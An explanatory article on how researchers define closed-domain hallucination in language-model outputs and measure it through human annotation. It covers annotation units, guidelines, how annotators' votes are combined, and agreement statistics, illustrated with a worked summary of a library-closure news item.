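# Measuring hallucination in closed-domain language model tasks by human annotation

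## What counts as an invented fact when the model is given its source?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People often give it a source to work from, such as a long report to summarize or a manual that explains what a warning light means. The output should then contain only what the source supports, but it often includes unsupported statements, such as a wrong figure or an invented quotation. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, or closed-domain hallucinations when the model was supposed to keep to a source.

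Annotators (people who label model outputs, called labelers in OpenAI's papers) compare each output with its source and mark whatever the source does not support. Researchers then turn the marks into a hallucination rate. In 2022, for instance, OpenAI reported a rate of 21% for its InstructGPT models and 41% for the older GPT-3. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators had to count, and researchers do not all count the same things.

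### Closed and open domains

OpenAI has defined the closed domain in two slightly different ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes closed-domain tasks as those where the output should contain no information that is absent from the input, such as summarization and closed-domain question answering. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a safety document, describes a model that is told to use only the information in a given context but makes up extra information. That instruction can be implicit, as in the card's example of a plain request to summarize an article.

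In an open-domain task, the model may draw on anything it learned in training. The card defines an open-domain hallucination as a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input. A task is closed-domain if the user supplies a text that is meant to limit the answer. Among the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper's appendix, "Who built the statue of liberty?" is open, while "Tell me how hydrogen and helium are different, using the following facts" is closed. The appendix's category names don't always match this distinction. It files a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth under "closed QA", although the question comes with a list of possible answers and no passage.

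"Hallucination" can refer to errors made with or without a source document, so readers can easily mistake the rate for one kind for the rate for the other. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. It reports rates of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Those figures don't measure how either model would treat a document it was given.

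Hallucination is much easier to measure in a closed domain because the annotator needs only the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The annotators used the article to judge whether it supported a summary, but they also needed Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether an unsupported summary was true anyway. OpenAI had the same difficulty with open-domain hallucinations in GPT-4. It had to collect real-world data that had been flagged as non-factual, review it and, where possible, build a "factual" set to compare against.

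Negative claims make the difference plainest. Nobody can search the whole world for a street protest and be certain that it never took place. Searching a short news item for one takes a few seconds. (A source of two hundred pages is slower work, but it still has a last page.)

### The library example

Suppose a newspaper prints this item about an imaginary English town:

> Westmere council voted by seven to four on Tuesday to close the town's Eastgate library. The closure will save £120,000 a year.

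A model summarizes it, at greater length than any sensible summary would need:

1. Westmere council has voted to close the Eastgate library.
2. The closure will save £210,000 a year.
3. Dozens of residents protested outside the meeting.
4. The council is short of money.
5. An Act of Parliament passed in 1964 governs public libraries in England.

Suppose too that the newspaper has its facts right and that nobody protested. The Act is real.

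| Statement | Does the source support it? | Is it true of the world? | Kind of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote to close | Yes | Yes | None |
| £210,000 | No | No | Contradiction |
| The protest | No | No | Addition |
| Short of money | Arguable | Unknown without the council's accounts | Addition, if it counts at all |
| The 1964 Act | No | Yes | Addition |

The source column records faithfulness, which is whether the output agrees with the source. The world column records factuality, which is whether the output is true. The two differ on the claim about the 1964 Act, which is true but doesn't appear in the newspaper. An annotator judging factuality accepts the claim, while one judging faithfulness marks it as a hallucination.

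Read literally, the InstructGPT paper's definition counts everything after the vote itself as invented, since none of it is in the input. But OpenAI told its labelers that a truthful summary avoids "making up details", and a labeler could reasonably decide that the 1964 Act was not made up, because it is real. The example in the system card is stricter and treats any information in the summary that was not in the article as a closed-domain hallucination, even if it is true.

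Researchers have not always kept factuality and faithfulness separate. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination, and warns that some researchers take the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. A reported measure of "factual correctness" may therefore compare outputs only with the source.

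### True and still a hallucination

If the newspaper had misprinted the figure and the real saving were £210,000, the model's sentence would be correct but still a closed-domain hallucination, because the source gives £120,000. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries for testing hallucination detectors, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell, which makes "water is odorless" a hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a more likely case, in which the context dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998.

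A correct statement can still be an error in a summary if the document doesn't support it, because the person who requested the summary wanted to know what the document contains. For example, a lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's mistakes left in, because they may be what the lawyer is looking for.

One argument against treating every addition as an error is that good human writers often add things. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge the journalist-written opening sentences of BBC articles alongside machine summaries. By the faithfulness standard, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained a hallucination, mostly background that the journalist knew and the rest of the article left out. Maynez and colleagues consider such additions acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. A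 hallucination count can therefore include good sentences, some of which are true.

This rarely mattered in that study, because more than 90% of the models' additions were also wrong about the world. Those models were small by present standards, however, and the one with the broadest general training had a larger share of true additions (6.6%) than a model without it (2.2%). Later models have far more factual knowledge, so more of what they add may well be true. The 90% figure should be rechecked before it is applied to them.

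### Contradiction and addition

The wrong figure and the invented protest are both unfaithful, but an annotator confirms them differently. The wrong figure is a contradiction, and the annotator can point to the different number in the newspaper item. To confirm an addition, such as the protest, the annotator has to read the whole source and check that nothing in it supports the claim.

Many papers use "intrinsic" for contradictions and "extrinsic" for additions, but Maynez and colleagues define the terms differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination is any unsupported statement that a model assembles from material in the source, and it need not contradict the source in the ordinary sense. One summary in their study described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London, but the article mentioned Khan and the mayoralty without confirming that he had held it. They would even call "President Obama"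 an intrinsic hallucination if an article named Obama and the office of President without connecting the two.

More recently, the pair has changed meaning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark uses "intrinsic" for anything unsupported by the information supplied with the request, and "extrinsic" for anything unsupported by the model's training data. The library protest, which is extrinsic under the older scheme, is therefore intrinsic under HalluLens. The words "contradiction" and "addition" avoid this confusion.

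### The council that may be short of money

"The council is short of money" is the hardest of the five sentences to classify. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document, which is surely right, since otherwise every paraphrase would be suspect. But a reader may not be able to infer this sentence. A council that closes a library and announces the saving is probably short of money, but it might have a surplus and have closed the library for another reason.

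In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) use the term "circumstantial inference" for statements that are plausible from the circumstances but lack direct evidence. In one of their conversations, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary refers to "their son", though nobody in the conversation calls him that. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller model, compared with 1% for BART, an older model with a different architecture. They argue that such an inference may be reasonable in small talk but becomes serious when a summary of a medical consultation turns a discussion of blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes.

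More than a third of the errors are circumstantial inferences, so two teams could read the same summaries, agree about every other sentence, and still publish quite different hallucination rates if only one of them counts these inferences as errors.

One response is to give annotators more options than yes or no. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds an "Out-Dependent" class for content, such as the 1964 Act, that nobody can verify without outside knowledge.

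Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition contains three choices, usually unstated: a reference world that determines what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for conflicts between sources of information. For example, a model might be given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answer that Holmes is fictional and has no address. A summarization researcher may call that answer a hallucination while a researcher on open-domain questions does not, because in the paper's terms the two researchers have chosen different reference worlds. For summarization, Liu, Gangal and colleagues let the source overrule all outside knowledge.

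Liu and colleagues' formula sorts claims into true, false and unknown, and counts an output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. The wrong figure is false because it contradicts the newspaper item. The protest is false only if we assume that anything the item omits did not happen that evening. Liu and colleagues make that assumption in their summarization example. Without it, the protest would be unknown and would not count as a hallucination, even though it is the most blatant invention in the summary. OpenAI's definitions don't need this assumption because they depend only on whether the information was in the input.

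### Why OpenAI measured this at all

OpenAI's rates compare models at different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. GPT-3 is a model at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers that people wrote. InstructGPT's SFT used about 13,000 prompts. The last stage, which produces InstructGPT, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt, OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. Those scores reflect what labelers liked overall, so whether RLHF reduces invention has to be tested.

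The stated goal of this training was a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty was the hardest to test because it requires comparing what a model writes with what it "believes" to be the correct answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the model as a big black box, whose beliefs nobody could determine. OpenAI instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. It used two proxies, the rate of invention on closed-domain tasks and performance on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. According to the paper, the two together capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

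The distinction is still in use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates output that matches the external world from output that matches the model's internal state. For the internal state it uses statistical confidence, where low confidence means that the model is likely to give conflicting answers. That is something researchers can estimate, though it is a good deal thinner than a belief. (The paper calls the match "faithful uncertainty", which has nothing to do with faithfulness to a source.)

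Closed-domain hallucination is a slightly odd proxy for truthfulness, because the output is checked only against the source. It can err in both directions. The 1964 Act counts against a model although it is true, while a faithful summary of a false article counts as free of hallucination. The case for using the measure is partly that it is convenient and partly that Maynez and colleagues found that most of what their models added was false.

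## How do annotators identify and label invented facts?

Even with a definition, an annotator labeling the Westmere library summary needs to know whether to give it one label or five, whether to read the newspaper item first, and what to do with a sentence that makes no sense. Researchers decide these things in advance in written guidelines, and their decisions can change the final rate substantially.

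Researchers usually choose the unit of text to label, then show annotators the output and its source and ask whether the source supports the output. Some also ask annotators for evidence. Several people typically label the same item, and the researchers then combine the labels and decide the difficult cases.

### How much text gets one label

The unit that annotators label can be the whole output, a sentence, a single claim, or a span, which is any stretch of words they mark. The table counts the library summary in several ways. Its last two columns differ only in whether the annotator accepts "The council is short of money" as a fair inference.

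| Unit | Hallucinated if the inference fails | Hallucinated if the inference passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Sentences | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Words, marking only "£210,000" in the second sentence | 26 of 41 (63%) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Words, marking the whole of the second sentence | 32 of 41 (78%) | 26 of 41 (63%) |

The same summary can be scored as anywhere from 49% to 100% hallucinated, and most of that variation is unrelated to how annotators read the newspaper item.

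The unit of annotation also affects whether a developer can see an improvement. Suppose the next version of the model writes only the first two sentences. This removes the protest, the shortage of money and the 1964 Act, but the annotator still labels the whole output "hallucinated" because of the wrong figure. The sentence-level rate falls to 50%, and the share of marked words falls to 6% if the annotator marks only the figure.

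Claims are harder to count than sentences. In "The closure will save £210,000 a year", one annotator might find a supported claim that the closure saves money and an unsupported claim about how much, and record one error in two claims. Another might treat the whole sentence as a single unsupported claim and record one error in one claim. A claim-level error rate therefore depends on how finely the annotator divides the text.

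Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 BBC articles and took five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from the journalist, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs. Three annotators read each pair, marked the spans of the summary that the article did not support, and labeled each span as intrinsic or extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it recombines material from the article. The annotators had practiced on other articles in two pilot rounds and had firm instructions not to let the quality of a summary affect their marks.

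Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, depending on the model. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries and intrinsic errors in 16.9% to 19.9%. Agreement between annotators on the labels for individual words, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Those models date from 2020 or earlier, so their hallucination rates are out of date, but the annotations still show that a comparison between models can depend on whether one counts summaries or words. PtGen can copy words from the article, while BertS2S was built on a model already trained on general text. PtGen made additions in 63.3% of its summaries and BertS2S in 64.1%, so PtGen looks slightly better. But PtGen's hallucinated spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1. Across all three annotators,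 the marked additions came to 12,075 words for PtGen and 9,302 for BertS2S, which makes PtGen about 30% worse by word count.

Span counts also depend on where annotators stop marking. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled six collections of human span labels, some with minimal spans and others with broader ones. Marked words made up 3% of the summaries in RAGTruth and 46.6% in a collection that reuses the summaries from Maynez and colleagues. Much of that gap probably comes from the far older models in the second collection, but Huang and Lane think the guidelines contributed.

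In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) treated the whole output as the unit of annotation, because one unsupported span is enough to make an output unsupported. They also pointed out that two spans can each be faithful but mislead when combined. Suppose an article reports that the mayor opened a swimming pool and that a councillor resigned on Friday. A summary could read "The mayor opened a swimming pool. She resigned on Friday." An annotator who checks each sentence separately might find support for both and miss that the mayor's resignation is invented.

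### Checking that the text makes sense

Faithfulness is hard to judge when the output is nonsense. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, ran a pilot in which workers could not agree whether sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday" were faithful. They responded with a decision tree:

1. The worker sees the sentence without its source and decides whether it makes sense or is nonsensical.
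2. If it makes sense, the worker decides whether it is grammatical or has minor problems. A sentence with minor problems still goes forward.
3. The worker reads the source and decides whether the sentence is faithful to it.
4. If it is unfaithful, the worker decides whether the information is missing from the source or conflicts with it.

Durmus and colleagues began with 1,000 sentences for each combination of model and dataset, and drew 200 of the meaningful ones for the faithfulness check. Five workers judged each sentence, and at least four had to find it meaningful for it to qualify. The last step separated additions from contradictions.

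They had already removed every sentence that copied all or part of a source sentence word for word, because such sentences are almost certain to be faithful. This makes sense for a study of errors, but it means the scores describe only the sentences that remained. For a version of PtGen on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, an average of 70% of workers called a sentence faithful, but about 70% of that model's sentences were copies and had been left out. If all the copies were faithful, the figure for everything the model wrote would be nearer 91%, not counting nonsensical sentences. Models trained on BBC articles copied no sentences, and their scores ranged from 39% to 61%.

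Rashkin and colleagues also hide the source at first. Annotators begin by judging whether everything in the output is "interpretable", meaning that they can tell what it claims. One of the paper's examples is a summary in which seismologists "put the magnitude at 7.9" without mentioning an earthquake. Readers are used to filling in what a writer leaves out, and an annotator who could see the article would supply the missing earthquake without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping annotators strict at this stage.

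Annotators judge attribution only for outputs they can interpret, so a model that often produces uninterpretable answers can still get a high attribution score. On a set of conversational questions, a small version of T5 (an early Google language model) with no training for the task scored 82.6% for attribution, and the same model after training scored 87.9%. But annotators could interpret only 43% of the untrained model's answers, against 99% of the trained model's. The share of all answers that were both interpretable and supported was about 36% for the untrained model and 87% for the trained one.

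### The "according to" question

Rashkin and colleagues formally define the second question in the scheme, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement *s*, understood as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The definition includes a time because a statement such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be true in one year and false in another.

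Most outputs are not complete statements by themselves. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model replies "25 years old", the annotator has to expand the reply into a full sentence with the same meaning, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and then check that sentence against the source. Linguists call the expanded sentence an explicature. The annotator may use the earlier conversation to work out what the reply means, but must ignore the source until the check. The scheme does not cover replies that expand into questions or commands.

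Annotators answered a yes/no question about whether the source fully supported all the information. They used the "according to" phrase to check their answer. This check works well on the 1964 Act in the library example. An annotator who knows that the Act exists may be inclined to accept the sentence, but "According to the newspaper item, an Act of Parliament passed in 1964 governs public libraries" is plainly wrong, because the item never mentions the Act.

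The phrase is less helpful for judging "The council is short of money", because the definition refers to "a chosen level of confidence" without setting that level. One team could accept a likely inference while another demanded certainty, and both would be applying the test correctly. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys.

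To check that the label measured what it should, researchers ran versions of T5 without giving them the source passage. Only 22% to 25% of those models' interpretable answers were attributable to the passage, compared with 87% to 88% for versions that had it. Similarly, a summarization system that only copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%, while one that wrote its own sentences scored 87.2%. These results are good evidence that the procedure detects large differences in faithfulness, but they don't show that annotators catch a single wrong date in a long summary.

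### Recording the evidence

A bare "yes" does not show whether the annotator found the supporting passage or skimmed the article and assumed it was there. In their pilot, Rashkin and colleagues required a written justification for every answer, which let them see how annotators had reached their mistakes but slowed the work. Annotators averaged 687 seconds per summary in the pilot and 308 seconds at the start of the main study, when justifications were optional. Rashkin and colleagues attributed most of the time saved to the reduction in typing.

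Pointing to the relevant place in the source is a form of evidence that takes less effort to provide. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) adapts the attribution scheme to do this. It criticizes labels that cover a whole document as not useful for people, and instead records whether each source sentence supports the answer, so a reader can go straight to the relevant line.

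Annotators cannot confirm that a detail, such as an invented protest, is an addition by pointing to a line in the source, because no line mentions it. Asking them to point to a supporting line mainly keeps them from accepting claims too easily, since an annotator who has to find the line about the protest will discover that there isn't one.

### Combining labels and settling disagreements

Suppose two of three annotators mark the sentence "The council is short of money" as unsupported. A majority rule would count it as hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues would not, because they counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Durmus and colleagues averaged the annotators' answers on faithfulness instead of taking a vote, so they would score the sentence as one-third faithful.

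Rashkin and colleagues used the majority vote of five raters. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) applies their scheme with three raters and requires two "yes" votes for an answer to count as attributable. A rater can also flag an item as corrupted instead of voting, in which case the other two must both vote "yes".

The same three annotators' marks on the same summaries can give different hallucination rates, depending on how many annotators must agree. When Maynez and colleagues required all three to agree, about 77% of the 2,000 model summaries contained a hallucination. For their later check on whether the hallucinations were true, they had 1,869 summaries (93%) with at least one marked hallucination, presumably because one annotator's mark was enough at that stage. In the version that Huang and Lane use, the figure is 91%, which would fit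 a majority rule.

Some recent datasets avoid choosing a threshold. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three people mark spans in each of 20,000 answers and captions, and published the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. Their source is an image, but the procedure can also be used when the source is a text.

In one example, someone asks a model in French what the black sheep in a picture is doing. The model answers that the sheep is grazing and that its lowered head shows this. All three annotators chose the label "invention", which is for things that are not in the image at all. One annotator marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer spans, and the third marked almost the whole answer as one span. Each word's score is the share of annotators who marked it, so the words for "black sheep" score 1, the words linking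 them to "grazing" score two-thirds, and the end of the answer scores one-third. Although all three annotators agreed that the answer contained an invention, a count of spans would give four, two or one, depending on the annotator.

Combining votes can't correct for a guideline that annotators have misunderstood, so researchers also try to address the causes of disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad and revised the instructions after the pilot to address common mistakes. The annotators then collected difficult cases, the researchers ruled on them, and recurring patterns were added to the guidelines. Mickus and colleagues ran a similar process for about a dozen annotators in each of four languages, mostly university students, who earned about €15 an hour. The annotators practiced on throwaway items, attended a briefing and shared a list of questions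 and answers. They could also change earlier labels.

Annotators can also decline to judge an item. Rashkin and colleagues let them flag an item if the text was garbled, the source was too vague, or judging it required expert knowledge. Flagged items are excluded from the scores, which removed up to 8.5% of a model's outputs on one dataset. Excluding display errors is sensible, but excluding items with technical sources is more worrying, because a model may well invent more when the material is difficult.

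### Rules for the hard cases

Maynez and colleagues allow any inference from the article, but Rashkin and colleagues accept only what follows directly from the source. For example, a table of population figures supports the statement that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in a town, even though the table doesn't include that statement. They also accept simple arithmetic, such as calculating a person's age from their date of birth.

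Even arithmetic can depend on background knowledge. A source that gives the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the annotator knows that those films make up the trilogy. Durmus and colleagues told workers to choose "unfaithful" if the source did not express the information, and made no exception for inference. Read literally, this rule would make the trilogy's total running time unfaithful, and certainly the council's shortage of money.

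A paraphrase can keep every fact in the source but change how certain it is, for instance by turning "may close" into "will close". None of the three older schemes has a rule specifically for this. The closest is in Rashkin and colleagues' instructions, under which misleading wording, missing context and even slight changes of detail make an output unsupported. They borrowed a standard from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American radio network, and asked annotators to consider whether the source's author would agree with the paraphrase, and a councillor who had said "may" would surely not agree with "will".

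Mickus and colleagues want models to admit doubt, so they told annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". This rule is reasonable for a model describing a blurry photograph, but it would be a poor one for summaries, where changing "the patient has diabetes" to "the patient may have diabetes" misreports the source.

**Common knowledge and true additions.** Durmus and colleagues told workers not to use general knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues were just as strict. In one example from their data, the source passage listed a song as from the musical *Carousel*, and annotators rejected an answer that added the correct year, 1945. In their instructions, a rugby summary fails because it names the stadium and calls the team, Saracens, "the sarries", while the article does neither. An answer that the New York subway opened in "late 1904" fails because the source gives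 only the year, 1904.

Names were unexpectedly hard to judge. A passage about an award referred to "she" and "Veneman", and the model's answer gave the name as Ann Veneman. Three of the five annotators rejected the answer because they could not be sure it was the same person. If one of the three had accepted it, the answer would have counted as supported. Rashkin and colleagues had to set standards for when a surname or an unqualified place name is enough.

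Maynez and colleagues handled true additions with a second round of labels, in which three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 summaries was true. A summary counted as true only if they found support for everything in it and it did not contradict the article. Agreement was higher than in the first round, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.91. For BertS2S, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. For PtGen, the figures were 24.7% and 2.6%.

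This seems the best available rule, since nobody has to decide whether a true addition is an error. Readers who want strict faithfulness can use the first number, and those who would accept the 1964 Act can add the second. The drawback is that annotators need a second round of checking with a search engine. The "Out-Dependent" label in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* separates such additions in a single round, but it doesn't record whether they are true.

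In an example from Rashkin and colleagues' instructions, a model answers a question about the palace of Versailles by calling Louis XIV "a very good person". The answer fails because the passage describes his building works but contains no opinion of his character. An opinion found in the source would pass the same test, because "according to the document" can introduce an opinion as well as a fact.

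When the source cannot answer a question, the correct reply is that the answer is not in the text. Durmus et al. and Maynez et al. studied only summaries, so this case did not arise. Rashkin et al. studied question answering, but they paired each question in their main set with a passage that was supposed to contain the answer.

Their scheme has a gap when applied to unanswerable questions. Annotators have to ignore relevance, so a model got full marks for answering a question about when the British Invasion in music took place with a list of bands, because the list was in the passage. A model could therefore avoid a question it could not answer by repeating something true from the passage. The reply "the passage does not say" is awkward to label, since it is a statement about the passage rather than one found in it. Anyone measuring hallucination on unanswerable questions needs a separate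 label for whether the model should have answered.

Mickus and colleagues come closer to labelling invented facts, because some of their questions falsely assume that something is in the image. An answer that accepts the false premise contains an invented fact, and all three annotators judged that the answer about the black sheep did so.

### What each unit costs and what it tells a developer

Even a yes/no label on a whole output takes time. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators took an average of 73 seconds to label an answer in a conversation, 194 seconds for a sentence about a table and 264 seconds for a news summary. Five people labeled each item, so one summary took about 22 minutes of paid work, and the 200 summaries from a single model took about 73 hours. Much of this time was probably spent reading the article, which annotators also have to do when they label any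 other unit of text.

Sentence labels add a decision for each sentence. To mark spans, annotators must choose where each one begins and ends, and often assign it a type. These studies didn't time the same annotators on different units, so the extra time is hard to estimate. The work is much more manageable when outputs are short, and Maynez and colleagues chose one-sentence summaries partly because they are easier to annotate.

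Labeling whole outputs lets a developer measure how often users will receive an output that contains an invented fact, which is the number that matters most to users. OpenAI used this kind of label for InstructGPT. But it doesn't show what went wrong, and an output with one bad word counts the same as one with five bad sentences. Labeling each sentence narrows down where the errors are. It suits long outputs, where nearly every response may contain some error and a response-level rate would be close to 100% for every model.

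Annotations help most in finding the cause of an error when they mark the span where it occurs and label its type. Durmus and colleagues collected a sentence in which a model wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". The article gave that date as her date of birth, and the model had combined it with a mention of her death in another sentence. Errors of this kind were common in models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Models trained on BBC articles more often added information that wasn't in the article, perhaps because the journalists' summaries in their training data did the same. A developer would treat the first problem as a failure to read the source and the second as a problem with the training data, but a yes/no label would not have distinguished them.

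Researchers can also convert spans into coarser labels later. Huang and Lane count a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps with it, and the same rule works for a whole output. Converting spans to sentence labels also removes most of the disagreement about boundaries, since a sentence gets the same label whether the annotator marked "£210,000" or the entire sentence. A team that has collected only yes/no labels must annotate the outputs against the source again if it later wants to know which words were wrong.

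## How far do annotators agree, and what do they miss?

Two annotators who follow the same guidelines can give the same sentence different labels. They can also agree on a wrong label because neither noticed the error. Most papers on hallucination report how often annotators agree, which takes only a second annotator and some arithmetic. To find the errors both missed, someone has to recheck the sentences they accepted.

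### Cohen's kappa

Suppose annotators A and B check the same 100 summary sentences against their sources.

| | B: hallucinated | B: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hallucinated | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| A: supported | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sentences, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each of them had picked 45 sentences at random, both would have picked about 20 of the same ones (0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025) and both would have passed over about 30 (0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025). Chance alone would therefore give 50.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was possible:

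kappa = (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.80

A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and researchers can use it when some items have two annotators and others have three.

### Why kappa falls when hallucinations are rare

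Now suppose A and B check 100 sentences from a better model. Both mark the same 2 sentences, each marks 5 more that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 88. They still agree on 90 sentences. But each has marked only 7, and two people who each marked 7 at random would agree on 87% of the sentences (0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87), so kappa drops to 0.23.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy theory harms relationships, a language model and a human rater agreed on whether a post expressed sadness 90% of the time, but kappa was only 0.26 because 96% of the posts were sad. Kappa can even be negative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave legal summaries the same grade for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point,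 yet their kappa was −0.11.

These low values reflect real disagreement about which sentences contain hallucinations. In the example above, A and B marked 12 sentences between them but agreed on only 2. Most of their 90% agreement comes from sentences that neither marked, so 0.23 is the better measure of how reliably people find hallucinations.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. With two labels, the expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items that annotators mark as hallucinated. For the 100 sentences from the better model, expected agreement is 13% and AC1 is 0.89. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable when one label dominates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats a warning that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa, because it assumes a different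 model of chance.

The difference matters in *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark. Three annotators checked 4,000 answers and 4,000 summaries, all meant to contain hallucinations, and reached an AC1 of 0.89 on the answers and 0.91 on the summaries. At least two of the three flagged 96% of the answers and 98% of the summaries. On such a set, annotators who labelled every item "hallucinated" without reading it would get an AC1 of 1. A report of a high AC1 or a low kappa should therefore include the share of hallucinated items.

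### Where a span begins and ends

Annotators who mark spans can find the same error and still appear to disagree. In the summary of the Westmere library item, suppose one annotator marks only the wrong figure, "£210,000", and another marks only the whole sentence containing it. They differ on 6 of the summary's 41 words, and their word-level kappa is 0.22.

In *ENOKI*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark unsupported text in 100 long answers about Wikipedia articles. The annotators agreed on about 80% of characters, with a kappa of 0.58. Some of the disagreement is probably about whether text is unsupported and some about where the unsupported text starts and ends, but a single coefficient can't separate the two. The unit of comparison also matters, since the paper's automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.867 by sentence but 0.569 by span against the settled human labels.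 F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Maynez and colleagues' word-level kappas of 0.67 to 0.73 are higher than *ENOKI*'s 0.58, but their annotators were marking single sentences.

### Borderline cases in FaithBench

*FaithBench* gives annotators four grades, and they apply neatly to the library summary:

- **Consistent:** the source supports the text, as with the vote to close the library.
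- **Benign:** the text is clearly a hallucination, but knowledge of the world, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. The 1964 Act is an example.
- **Questionable:** people would differ over whether it is a hallucination at all, as they would over the council's shortage of money.
- **Unwanted:** the text is clearly a hallucination and not benign, as with the wrong figure and the protest.

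Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked spans in summaries by ten models. Each batch had at least two annotators, and most had three. An annotator's grade for a summary was the worst grade they gave any span in it, and alpha compares only these summary grades. This hides some disagreement, because two people who both mark the £210,000 as unwanted count as agreeing even if they differ about every other sentence.

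Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted grades. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries were added as a third class. Agreement falls as borderline summaries are included, as one would expect if they really are hard to classify.

FaithBench's annotators worked in two rounds. They first labeled alone, then met to discuss their disagreements, and were encouraged to keep their original labels if they were confident. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round and rose a great deal in the second. The published alphas seem to describe the labels after discussion, so they overstate how far two people working separately would agree. On the other hand, the summaries were unusually hard, because FaithBench concentrates on those that automatic detectors had disagreed about.

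Including or excluding the gray grades can change a model's rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of these summaries, which placed it fourth of ten models. With questionable and benign cases included, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. More careful annotation would not settle which rank it deserves, because that depends on whether a true addition counts as a fault.

### Answering the wrong question

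Other disagreements come from annotators who misunderstand the task. For *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) asked professional linguistic annotators to check summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings sentence by sentence. Five models had each summarized 100 transcripts, on three topics per transcript. The transcripts were 800 to 1,200 words long, and one task, covering consistency and relevance for a topic, took 36 minutes on average.

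Two people both labeled part of the material. Their kappas for factual consistency were 0.42 on the interviews and 0.34 on the council meetings. If each annotator flagged about 20% of the sentences (a guess, but in line with the error rates in the paper), a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed on 81% of sentences, but that both flagged only a little over a third of the sentences that either one flagged.

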